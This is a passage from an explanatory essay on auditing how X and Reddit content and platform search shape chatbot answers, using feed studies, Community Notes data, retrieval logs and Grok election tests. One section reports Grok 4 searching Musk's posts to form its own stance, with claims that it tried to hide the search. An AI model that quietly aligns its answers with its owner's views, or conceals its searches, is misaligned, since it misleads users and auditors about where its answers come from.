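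These findings don't show that Musk created the tilt. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), published before he bought the company, used a control group of nearly two million daily users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. TikTok has shown a similar tilt. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained test accounts on partisan videos and recorded what TikTok recommended over 323 week-long runs. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content matching their side than those trained on Democratic videos. An auditor therefore needs measurements from before and after a policy to attribute a tilt to it.

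### From the feed to the search

A chatbot that searches X gets its posts from a search, which may rank them quite differently from a user's feed. A feed predicts what one person will react to, while a search also has to match a query. The reply mechanism that Epstein and colleagues describe depends on a user's own history of angry replies, which a model sending queries normally doesn't have. But a search that sorts by popularity could favor posts with many likes, as the feed does. A skewed feed is a good reason to test the search, but it isn't evidence that the search is skewed in the same way.

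X also moderates search and feeds separately. Its *Our range of enforcement options* lists excluding a post from search results as one measure and removing it from the "For you" and "Following" timelines as another, so a post could be missing from search but present in feeds, or the other way round. X also has separate grounds for hiding accounts from search. *About search rules and restrictions* says that X may filter out accounts for posting similar messages across several accounts, and *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* adds low quality and, in some countries, legal demands as grounds. An audit should record the country it searches from, because the posts it can find may differ by country.

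To measure visibility, an auditor can save a random set of posts soon after people write them and check each one again later. Opening the direct link shows whether the post still exists, and searching for its exact words shows whether search can find it. If the link works but the search fails repeatedly, X has probably limited the post, though a technical fault could produce the same result. If the link fails, the author may have deleted the post or X may have removed it. Posts hidden from search could still reach a model through thread fetch, which is also worth testing.

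Comparing the search tool's two sort orders gives a rough estimate of ranking's effect. Suppose the same query returns 60% of its posts from group A when sorted by "Latest" and 75% when sorted by "Top". Group A's posts outnumber the others by 1.5 to 1 in the first list and 3 to 1 in the second, so the "Top" ranking favours A by about 2 to 1. This estimate assumes that "Latest" represents all visible posts, and it cannot detect posts that X has excluded from both lists.

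A feed can affect which posts a chatbot finds even if the chatbot's search never uses that feed. Conservative posts in the feed might provoke Democrats into replying, which would add to the posts available to search, but might eventually drive them away, and then anything else they would have written would be missing. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X than those who stayed on the chronological one, so ranking can influence who remains active.

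### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, adds text to a post and leaves the post up. It works in four steps:

1. A user enrolled as a contributor writes a note on a post, classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and adds an explanation with links.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
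3. An algorithm looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree.
4. If the note says the post is misleading and the algorithm rates the note helpful, X shows it under the post.

The third step uses a statistical model whose basic version Wojcik and colleagues published in 2022. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, and $i_u$ adjusts for how generous or harsh rater $u$ is. The product $f_u f_n$ captures viewpoint. It is positive when a note appeals to people who usually rate as $u$ does, and negative when it puts them off. The model learns these viewpoint scores from past ratings, so nobody has to state a party. The term $i_n$ is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint, and a note appears only if $i_n$ is high enough.

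A note with more approval can therefore rank below one with less. For example, 80 raters from one camp and 20 from the other might assess two notes. If 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one approve of the first note, it has 74% approval overall. The second note has 65% approval in each camp. A plain vote would favour the first note, but the algorithm would attribute most of that note's support to the raters' viewpoint and rank the second one higher.

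Wack and Warren examined how often this process produces a visible note on posts that people doubt. They searched X's public Community Notes data from October for 29,294 posts that were still online and that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written at least one note on 15.6% of the posts, but only 3.3% had a note on display, so about four in five posts with notes showed none to readers.

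Some of those notes could never have appeared, because X's scoring code bars notes that vouch for a post from display, however highly people rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on queried posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% versus 50.0%). Among posts that Grok judged false, 25.4% received a note calling them misleading, and only 27.5% of those posts had one on display. We can't tell from these figures how many of the other notes weren't displayed because raters disagreed and how many because too few people rated them.

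These verdicts come from Grok and are a rough guide to accuracy. Wack and Warren cite a test in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, though the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. The sample also leaves out deleted posts. If users tend to delete their posts after a note appears, the true share of posts that ever displayed a note is higher than 3.3%.

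Notes also arrive late for a chatbot that answers within a minute. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 showed one before the first question to Grok, and half of the notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after that question. A chatbot asked about breaking news will usually read the posts before any correction is visible. A note on an older post could help only if the search results include its text, which an auditor should check. Notes might also affect ranking, since Slaughter and colleagues found that they reduce engagement with false posts.

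### Dating departures

To measure the indirect effect, researchers usually compare people's behaviour before and after an event. The comparison is simple, but it credits the event with everything else that happened at the time. A better design subtracts the change in a group that the event shouldn't have affected:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

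$T$ is the average for the affected group and $C$ is the average for the comparison group. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

Posting fell by about the same amount on X and Facebook between 2020 and 2024, but most of the partisan shift on X remains after subtracting the change on Facebook. Something specific to X therefore probably affected who was posting, though surveys four years apart can't show whether it was the purchase, the return of banned accounts or something else.

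A comparison group doesn't always solve the problem. Iyer describes a study by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic of views and reposts on X in 2024. They used a statistical test to find when engagement with Musk's posts jumped, and the result was July 13, the day he endorsed Trump. They compared his posts with those of other prominent accounts and estimated that his gained about 6.4 million extra views, an increase of 138%. They considered the possibility that X had adjusted its algorithm in his favour.

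But July 13 was also the day a gunman shot Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. An endorsement from the platform's owner that day would have attracted enormous attention under any ranking. Other prominent accounts aren't a fair comparison, because few were at the centre of the same story. Choosing the date by looking for the biggest jump also makes a large before-and-after difference more likely. When Graham and Andrejevic compared Republican and Democratic accounts, the Republican accounts gained views but not reposts, and the evidence for algorithmic bias was weaker.

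Elections similarly complicate studies of users leaving a platform. Iyer reports that more than 700,000 users joined Bluesky in the weeks before mid-November 2024 and links this to concerns about Musk and political bias. The US presidential election was on November 5, so some may have joined in reaction to the result. Users can also join Bluesky without leaving X. Even if all of them were Americans who quit X, they would have been less than 2% of its US users, although their share of posts could have been much larger if they posted heavily.

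A rival's launch is even harder to account for. If people leave X when Threads opens, the new app may have attracted users who were happy with X. Or they may have wanted to leave since a rule change but had nowhere to go until then. In the second case, the rule change partly caused the departures, and an analyst who subtracts every departure around the launch will remove some of the rule's effect.

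Randomized experiments avoid much of this. Threads launched and Twitter became X in July 2023, just as Gauthier and colleagues were recruiting, but both events affected people on both feeds, so they can't explain a difference between the groups. The results might still have been different without these events. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a switch to a chronological feed and found that it lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of the months.

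Nobody outside X can assign a moderation policy at random, so the most practical approach is to follow a fixed set of accounts from well before an event. The auditor records whether each one disappears, goes silent or posts less, and counts new accounts separately. The set has to include people who leave. In their study of coordinated activity, Hickey and colleagues kept only accounts that had posted both before and after the purchase, which suits a study of how the remaining accounts behaved but would hide an exodus.

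Timing alone doesn't show why people left, either. Hickey and colleagues cite research showing reduced activity among environmental activists and moves to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky after the purchase. That research and the Democratic users' complaints in Pew's survey are consistent with people leaving because of Musk's changes, but neither connects a departure to a particular rule. It would help to ask people why they stopped posting, preferably soon afterwards, before they simplify their reasons in hindsight.

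### Reddit's local rules

On X, one company sets the rules for everyone. Reddit consists of separate communities, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write most of the rules and remove posts that break them. Reddit's staff enforce a smaller set of rules across the whole site and can ban a community or "quarantine" it, which warns visitors about offensive material before they enter. Hickey and colleagues cite studies in which bans of hateful communities reduced hate speech across Reddit and quarantines reduced activity inside the affected communities.

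A single visibility rate for each group can therefore be misleading on Reddit. If $q_{gc}$ is the share of group $g$'s posts that go to community $c$, and $v_{gc}$ is the fraction of those posts that stay up, then the group's overall rate is

$$v_g = \sum_c q_{gc}\, v_{gc}$$

A strict community might remove 30% of its posts and a relaxed one 5%, with each treating groups A and B alike. If A writes 80% of its posts in the relaxed community and the rest in the strict one, while B does the reverse, 90% of A's posts survive but only 75% of B's. The gap comes entirely from where each group posts, though an auditor looking at the site as a whole might suspect political bias.

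Moderation differs between subreddits, which also affects the posts a chatbot finds. A question about medicine may lead it to a community whose moderators require sources, while a question about a celebrity may lead to one that allows almost anything. The auditor needs to record which subreddit each retrieved post came from and read that subreddit's rules.

Reddit has one advantage over X for an auditor, which is that its communities change their rules at different times. The auditor can compare a community that has just banned political posts with a similar one that hasn't. Outside events, such as an election or a rival's launch, should affect both. The comparison is imperfect, because moderators often tighten rules after a surge of bad posts, and the surge might have faded anyway. Users may also move their banned posts to the comparison community, which would make the rule look more effective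 than it was.

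## Recording what the chatbot searches for and cites

An auditor has to log a chatbot's searches to learn which posts it finds, because surveys and moderation checks only describe the posts it could find. The auditor can get the retrieval rates, $r_g$, in the formula for what a model reads from this log. The log can also show that a search was so narrow that almost none of the platform's users could have appeared in the results.

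### Keeping a retrieval log

The auditor starts by writing down the questions and fixing their exact wording, then asks each one several times, always in a fresh conversation. Repeats matter because the model may search differently each time. If it does something in a fraction $p$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ repeats all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a chatbot behavior affects a fifth of answers, repeating a question ten times has an 11% chance of missing it. A behavior that never appears in $n$ repeats could still have a true rate as high as about $3/n$, so one that is absent from 30 repeats could still occur in one answer in ten.

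For each run the auditor saves the answer and the items below. The middle column describes xAI's developer tools.

| Item | What xAI provides | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version, tools, filters | The auditor's own request | Services in between can change the tools |
| Search queries | Every attempted call, with its arguments | The list includes failures, such as fetching a deleted post |
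| Returned posts | A count by default | The text may need a special request |
| Sources encountered | A list of web addresses | The model may have dismissed some of them |
| Inline citations | Links and their positions in the answer | The model decides whether to cite at all |

Search settings belong in the log even if the auditor's code never changes, because a service can change its defaults. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, used to turn on X search automatically when a developer requested web search with an xAI model. On September 21, 2026, xAI began charging for each post fetched instead of each search, and OpenRouter now leaves X search off unless the developer asks for it. A script that requested only web search could therefore have searched X as well in August but not in October.

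Filters can also fail without an error message. xAI ignores dates in the wrong format, so a search meant to cover September might cover every month. Nous Research warns that Grok may still answer when no posts match a filter, so the log should record empty searches too.

The price is manageable. At $5 per 1,000 posts, asking 50 questions 20 times each would cost about $220 if every answer fetched 44 posts, as one of xAI's sample requests did. The model's own processing costs extra.

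The auditor then classifies the sources by a rule written before looking at the results. In an example from Iceland, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) places each news outlet on a left-right scale according to its audience's politics in a 2024 national survey, then counts how often a public information chatbot cited each outlet. Anyone with the survey can repeat the classification. But only 153 references matched a surveyed outlet, and a rule based on what the outlets publish might rank them differently.

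Posts need to be classified by author, because a count by website puts everything on X in one category. *What did Elon change?* (2025) examined Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, and found that it cited @grok 232 times and @elonmusk 186 times. Finding the author can take an extra step, since some post addresses in xAI's source lists contain a number but no username. This step is best done the same day, in case the post disappears.

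Kish's formula also gives an effective number of authors when each author's count of retrieved posts replaces a respondent's weighted posts. If forty people wrote one post each, the result is 40. If one person wrote 31 of the forty posts and nine others wrote one each, the result is about 1.6.

### When Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views

The model's queries determine whose posts can be used in the answer, and search operators can narrow the results further. The operator "from:" limits results to a single account, which reduces every other account's retrieval rate to zero.

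xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and within two days users had noticed it using that operator on the company's owner. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with a one-word limit. The chat window displayed its searches. Grok looked on the web for Musk's stance and then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

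The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented the behaviour first. In his test, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). If we count those 54 as one voice and the other ten as separate voices, the effective number of voices is 1.4. TechCrunch also reproduced the searches on immigration and abortion, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. A question about the best type of mango didn't trigger such searches, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

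The 19 posts Willison's query returned all came from one author, so they would have been the same even if millions of Democrats had left X or returned to it. An auditor who measured only the platform's users would have missed that author's influence on the answers.

These reports don't show how often it happened, and a collection of screenshots can't, because people are more likely to post when they see something odd. Willison reproduced the search on his first attempt and knew of two other examples, but he also found a user whose Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran three web searches and two X searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

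Observers disagreed about why Grok searched for Musk's opinion. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the behavior deliberate deception, citing the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had noticed Grok trying to hide the search. Willison thought it was probably unintended, since Grok readily disclosed its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk and called for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it identified xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The difference between Grok's responses to "who do you" and "who should one" questions fits his explanation well.

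xAI gave much the same account. By July 13 it had added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder reported. On July 15 it said that Grok, when asked what it thought, had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt again, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate change, which Willison (2025) also quotes, told it to avoid searching X or the web when asked about its own identity or preferences.

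xAI published both changes, which is more than outsiders usually get, but it gave no figures for how often the searches happened before or after. An auditor could still run the original questions on today's model, in both wordings, and count the queries that contain Musk's name. If thirty runs produced no such query, that would suggest that these searches are now uncommon for those questions, but not that they have stopped entirely.

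### What citations leave out

Grok's search queries revealed this behaviour. Someone who saved only the final one-word answers would have seen no reason to investigate. Even a full list of citations can be an inaccurate record of what a model has read.

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages in search logs with the pages cited in 13,929 answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models in March and April 2025. The table gives the median for each model family.

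| Model family | Pages in the search log | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4o appears to cite its sources the most faithfully of the three, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had removed pages the model didn't cite from its logs. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that weren't in its log. These models are long out of date and the study didn't cover Grok, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current products. Still, a log that matches the citations perfectly may be complete, or the company may have removed the uncited pages.

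The difference between what a chatbot retrieves and what it cites matters for deciding what to fix. Suppose a model retrieves 40 posts, 20 from group A and 20 from group B, and cites eight, six of them from A. The search was balanced, and the imbalance arose when the model wrote the answer. An auditor who had only the citations would report that A supplied 75% of the sources and might blame the search.

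xAI's *Citations* describes two separate records. One lists every source Grok encountered, including those it judged irrelevant, and the other contains the links placed in the text. The first probably overstates what an answer rests on and the second may understate it, so it is worth calculating each group's share from both. A citation doesn't prove influence either, since a model can settle on an answer and then attach a link that agrees with it.

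### What outsiders can obtain

Developer interfaces now provide most of the data needed to record a chatbot's searches and citations. xAI's *Tool Usage Details* explains how to retrieve each query with its arguments. OpenAI provides the complete list of pages its model consulted if the developer requests it. It usually provides the search queries too.

The text of the posts that Grok read is harder to get. xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests* lists an option for receiving the output of X searches through its own software kit, but none for its other main interface. *Tool Usage Details*, however, says that xAI's interface doesn't return these outputs. xAI last updated both pages on October 10, 2026, so the dates don't show which is right, and the only way to find out is to try the option. If it fails, the auditor can look up each listed post through X's own developer interface, which can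 also search the archive and retrieve user profiles. Running Grok's queries there is a useful comparison, although X may rank the results differently for outside developers.

Developer interfaces don't always behave like the apps the public uses. They may have different system prompts and safeguards, and they lack a user's history. Typing a small batch of the same questions into the consumer app by hand will show whether the two differ. Manual entry is also the only option for products without a comparable developer interface.

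Researchers have only patchy legal rights to this data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and it lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide the public data. A request for internal data could plausibly cover how X's search ranks posts, but it is less clear that it could cover a chatbot's retrieval logs, because the act regulates platforms and search engines. In the United States, companies decide what to disclose about their chatbots' reliability on elections, and state laws on frontier AI focus on catastrophic risks.

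### Six chatbots on US election questions

That last point comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit published in September 2026 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. The audit covered Grok 4.3 and the default free models from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

ISD wrote 20 questions for each of ten states. Fifteen of each set were questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether someone can vote by mail in Ohio, and five were leading questions based on disputed claims about, for example, hacked voting machines. In mid-June 2026, ISD asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. It collected five models' answers through OpenRouter with web search on, and Meta's by hand from its chatbot.

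On the ordinary questions, 60% of the 9,757 citations were to government sites and about 25% were to civic nonprofits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited government sites 95% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash only 38%, yet they were the two most accurate models. News media made up a larger share of citations on leading questions, at 40%.

The chatbots rarely cited social media, except for Meta's model, Muse Spark. Social media made up 4% of its citations on ordinary questions and 20% on leading ones. On the leading questions, nearly all of Muse Spark's social media citations went to Instagram and Facebook, which Meta owns, and most of Gemini's few went to YouTube, which Google owns. But none of Grok's 400 answers linked to X, its own company's platform.

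Grok could have read X posts and then cited a county website, because de la Fuente and colleagues recorded only the sources that models cited. OpenRouter's default at the time would probably have switched X search on, but the paper doesn't report that setting. The questions also matter, since a voting deadline has an official answer, unlike the public mood about a tariff. The audit is good evidence that Grok rarely cites X posts for facts about voting, but weak evidence about what it cites when asked about people's opinions.

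Each question was run only once per language, so small differences between models could be chance. Muse Spark's lead in social media citations is too large to be chance, but some of it could come from the method, because only Meta's answers came from a consumer product.

### The complaint about left-leaning outlets

Some American conservatives say that Grok relies on the liberal press, despite its owner's politics. The Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, put several questions to Grok on September 22, 2025, and sorted the outlets it cited by their ratings from AllSides, a company that grades news media for bias. Grok cited 19 outlets in an answer comparing two heads of the Federal Communications Commission: eight left-leaning, eight centrist and three right-leaning. It cited 25 left-leaning and centrist outlets, and no right-leaning ones, in an answer on whether Donald Trump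 was a good president.

The group's free-speech project repeated the complaint on election day that November. MRC Free Speech America (2025) showed Grok three sample ballots and asked whom to vote for. Grok recommended Democrats, and for Virginia it cited Wikipedia six times, as well as the Associated Press, The Washington Post, The Guardian and CNN.

These counts are believable, but they cover only a handful of answers. Even if the 19 outlets had been independent draws, the true share of right-leaning outlets could have been anywhere from about 3% to 40%. The shares also depend heavily on the rating rule. Moving two of the eight left-leaning outlets to the centre would cut the left's share from 42% to 32%, and people disagree about where a wire service such as the Associated Press belongs. The same study presents "visibility scores" as evidence about X's algorithm, but these are weaker still,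 because the researchers got them by asking Grok to rate the outlets.

Other chatbots also cite few right-leaning outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the news sources cited by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of news citations, while right-leaning ones received between 0.3% and 1.2%. We can't rank Grok against these models because the study counted citations rather than outlets and used a different scale, but its results suggest that the shortage of right-leaning sources is common to AI search. Wikipedia is also a common source, accounting for 12.3% of the 3,481 links in *AI and Elections*, States United's audit of AI platforms.

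ISD's audit is only an indirect test because it didn't rate outlets as left or right. It found that no model tended to cite partisan sources, and that most citations for practical questions about voting were to governments and nonprofits. The Media Research Center asked for political judgments, which require a model to use commentary, so both findings could be correct.

Whether a source mix is biased depends on what the search could have returned. A model that picked at random from freely readable news would still cite more from whichever side publishes more of it. The Icelandic chatbot leaned the other way, with 57% of its matched references going to outlets with right-leaning audiences. It never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In Japan, where major news outlets block AI crawlers, the Communist Party's open website and newspaper were among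 the sources chatbots cited most for voting advice, according to Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia. A proper test of the complaint would compare Grok's citations with the articles its search could reach on the same day.

The complaint also concerns news outlets, while posts on X come mostly from individuals. Törnberg estimates that Republicans wrote a modest majority of the political posts by US voters on X in 2024. So for the same answer, Grok could read mostly Republican posts and mostly left-leaning news, and a combined score might make its sources look balanced. The log should keep separate totals for X and the web.

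## Testing how much the feed changes the answers

A retrieval log shows which posts a chatbot read, but the chatbot might have given the same answer without them. An on/off test checks this by asking the same model the same questions with platform search on and off. Two election studies from 2026 included tests of this kind on Grok. In the Japanese study, switching off only X search barely changed the average answer. Grok mostly stopped answering in the US study, where all search was switched off.

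### What an on/off test estimates

For a single question, the test compares how often the model gives a particular answer under each setting:

$$D = P_{\text{on}} - P_{\text{off}}$$

If Grok recommends a party in 42% of its answers with X search and 40% without it, $D$ is 2 points. The auditor should ask each question many times and alternate between the two settings, so that breaking news affects both.

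$D$ is the effect of making the search available, whether or not the model uses it. If the model uses X search in a fraction $k$ of its answers, and the tool makes no difference when unused, the effect on the answers that used it is $D/k$. For example, if 41% of the answers used the search, an overall difference of 2 points would be a difference of about 5 points among those answers.

The result also depends on whether web search stays on. If it is on in both settings, the test measures what the platform adds to the web, but if one setting has no live search at all, the test measures the effect of all live information together. Leaving web search on still doesn't completely isolate the effect of the posts, because a model that reads ten posts may open fewer news articles, which can also change the answer.

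X's audience can matter even if turning on X search doesn't change a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot backs a tariff in half of its answers without X search. With the search on, it reads equal numbers of posts from supporters and opponents, and still backs the tariff half the time. If most of the opponents then leave X, the posts it reads become one-sided and its answers may change. Conversely, X search might change many answers because posts are newer than web pages, even though any audience would have supplied the same news.

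### X search and voting advice in Japan

The most direct test of X search used Japan's general election of February 8, 2026. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked chatbots which of eleven parties an invented voter should choose on the ballot where people vote for a party instead of a candidate. The chatbots included two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that could search only the web and one that could also search X.

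Each prompt, in Japanese, described a man or a woman in an urban or rural part of one of eleven regions. It included either no political opinion or one of 24 (a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on each of twelve issues). The researchers gave all 1,100 prompts to both versions on each of the last seven days up to the vote. This should have produced 7,700 answers per version, but after excluding errors they had 7,637 from the web-only version and 7,602 from the version with X. Neither version ever refused to pick a party.

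With X search on, X became the most-cited site, ahead of the business newspaper Nikkei. The paper counts 6,194 links to X in one place and 6,920 in another. Either way, about a sixth of all links went to X, a little less than one per answer.

The recommendations hardly changed on average.

| Party | Change with X search, in points |
|---|---|
| Reiwa Shinsengumi (radical left) | +1.9 |
| Team Mirai | +0.7 |
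| Social Democratic Party (left) | +0.6 |
| Centrist Reform Coalition | +0.5 |
| Japan Conservative Party (right) | +0.4 |
| Japanese Communist Party (far left) | −1.0 |
| Liberal Democratic Party (LDP, conservative) | −1.4 |

The other four parties must have lost about 1.7 points between them, since the changes add up to zero. The three parties furthest to the left gained 1.5 points in total, so the shift was slightly leftward. Stanford APARC describes this as X search amplifying left-leaning recommendations in Japan, which makes the effect sound bigger than it was.

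Miyazaki and Hall note that the leftward shift contradicts the view, based on the United States, that content on X leans right. They suggest the reason may be specific to Japan, where X is the most widely used social platform and candidates from across the political spectrum post on it. This is plausible, but they didn't measure who wrote the posts Grok read. A broad range of candidates would also explain a shift toward small parties better than a shift toward the left.

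### Whether the Japanese shifts could be chance

The paper doesn't give confidence intervals for these shifts, but its regression tables contain enough information to estimate them. The tables imply that the LDP's share fell from about 28.7% to 27.4%, and the Communists' from about 29.5% to 28.4%. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on each change would be about 1.4 points, so either could be due to chance.

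That calculation overstates the margin, because much of the variation in the answers comes from differences between the prompts, such as whether the voter supports nuclear power, and both versions answered the same mix of prompts. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt reduces the margin to about 0.9 points for the LDP and 0.7 for the Communists, which makes both losses slightly larger than chance would explain. Reiwa's gain is less likely to be due to chance. The LDP and the Communists took about 57% of recommendations, so Reiwa had at most 43%, and even at that level the margin would be only about 1.6 points.

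The same tables show much larger changes on individual issues. The rows below give the share of answers recommending the Communists to a voter with the stated opinion. The changes are calculated before rounding.

| Voter's opinion | Web only | Web and X | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace nuclear power with renewables | 92% | 67% | −25 |
| Keep the current number of seats in parliament | 84% | 62% | −22 |
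| Make it easier for foreigners to settle | 75% | 63% | −11 |
| Don't increase defence spending | 76% | 87% | +11 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | 30% | 46% | +16 |

Each percentage is based on about 300 answers, so the changes have a margin of error of six to eight points. X search therefore had a real and sometimes large effect on what Grok told a voter with a particular opinion. Across the twelve left-leaning opinions, the Communists' share changed by an average of about 8 points, up or down, while chance alone would produce less than 2. But the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, and the average over all prompts changed by only a point.

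Voters who gave no opinion also got different advice. Grok recommended the LDP to 49.8% of them with web search alone and to 40.7% with X as well, though with about 300 answers in each condition, the difference is barely outside the margin of error. An auditor should publish $D$ for each question as well as the average, because a party's total can stay the same even when a chatbot's advice has changed a lot, for example if it moves anti-nuclear voters away from the party and supporters of separate surnames toward it.

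Two other differences between the versions could have contributed to the effect. The prompt told one version to "search the web" and the other to "search the web and X", so the instructions changed along with the tool. Newspapers were also the main source in 48.0% of the web-only answers but 41.2% of those with X, so some of the effect may come from reading less of Nikkei. To separate these influences, an auditor could keep the wording identical and save the web pages as well as the posts.

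### What happened without web search

In March, five weeks after the election, Miyazaki and Hall also ran a few tests on newer models, with and without web search. The table shows how much more often each model recommended the Communists to a left-leaning voter than to a voter with no stated opinion.

| Model | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 points | +60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 points | +40 points |
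| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 points | +42 points |

This is a problem for the paper's main explanation, which attributes the Communists' success to their freely readable website. If the models had depended on finding that site through live search, turning search off should have weakened the pattern considerably, but in these three models it didn't. The site may still have influenced them through training. The pattern did weaken substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they lost web access.

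Grok 4.20's chance of recommending the LDP differed between right-leaning and left-leaning voters by 38 points with web search and 50 without. Search made a much larger difference when right-leaning voters were compared with voters who gave no opinion. A right-leaning opinion then lowered the chance of an LDP recommendation by 33 points with search and raised it by 29 without. But both of those figures depend on just four answers, because only four of the 100 prompts in each setting gave no opinion.

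### Grok and GPT on 479 American races

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, ran the American test. On October 21, 2026, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each, with search on. The prompt gave only the name of the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge.

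Convovo published the individual answers and the code. The counts below come from that data, as reported by 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Where necessary, the numbers of Republican, Democratic and other picks were calculated by subtraction.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with search on | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Picked the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Picked the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
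| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Races refused all three times, search off | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

Grok chose the Republican in about 92% of its major-party picks, and GPT chose the Democrat in about 97%. These percentages leave out refusals. Grok recommended Republicans in 66% of all its answers, and GPT recommended Democrats in 75%. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore uses the wrong denominator, as does the summary in Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

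The models' preferences didn't simply follow the local vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat if the Republican was involved in a scandal, such as sexual harassment claims.

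The sources also differed. Grok's results included X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

Convovo then switched search off and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In a first run of 30 races, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined the other five, while Grok refused 27 times and picked three Democrats. In the full set, Grok refused all three times in 92% of the races. Parikh concluded that GPT's picks came mostly from its training, while Grok's result came from the terms it searched for and the sources it found.

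### Why this implicates search but not X

Without search, Grok rarely answered, so search clearly affected whether it would name anyone. It is less clear whether search also produced the Republican lean. Grok may have learned that lean in training and shown it only when it had enough information to answer. The three Democratic picks count against this, since a model that favoured Republicans as strongly as Grok did with search would almost never pick three Democrats in a row. But Grok chose which races to answer, and those three may have been unusual. The 38 races in the full set where it didn't refuse every time would be a better test.

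The model also writes its own search terms, which complicates the on/off test further. Grok tended to look up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT looked up healthcare and abortion. Parikh suspects that both were looking for reasons to support a preference they already had. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, quotes him as saying that the model has an implicit set of values about what matters. If so, turning off search removes the evidence for a preference that training created, and some of the model's own lean will look like an effect of search.

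林 also notes that Convovo changed two things at once by removing search and listing the candidates, when the original question gave only the race. Convovo ran another version without search that kept the original wording. That comparison is cleaner, but a model that doesn't know who is running has an obvious reason to refuse.

These results don't isolate the effect of X, because Convovo switched off all search together and so has no results for Grok with the web on and X off. X also can't account for most of the lean toward Republicans. If X appeared in 41% of the 1,437 answers, about 848 answers had no X results. Even if those 848 included all of Grok's refusals, Democratic picks and other picks, at least 363 of them must have been Republican picks. Republicans would still have won 81% of the major-party picks made without X.

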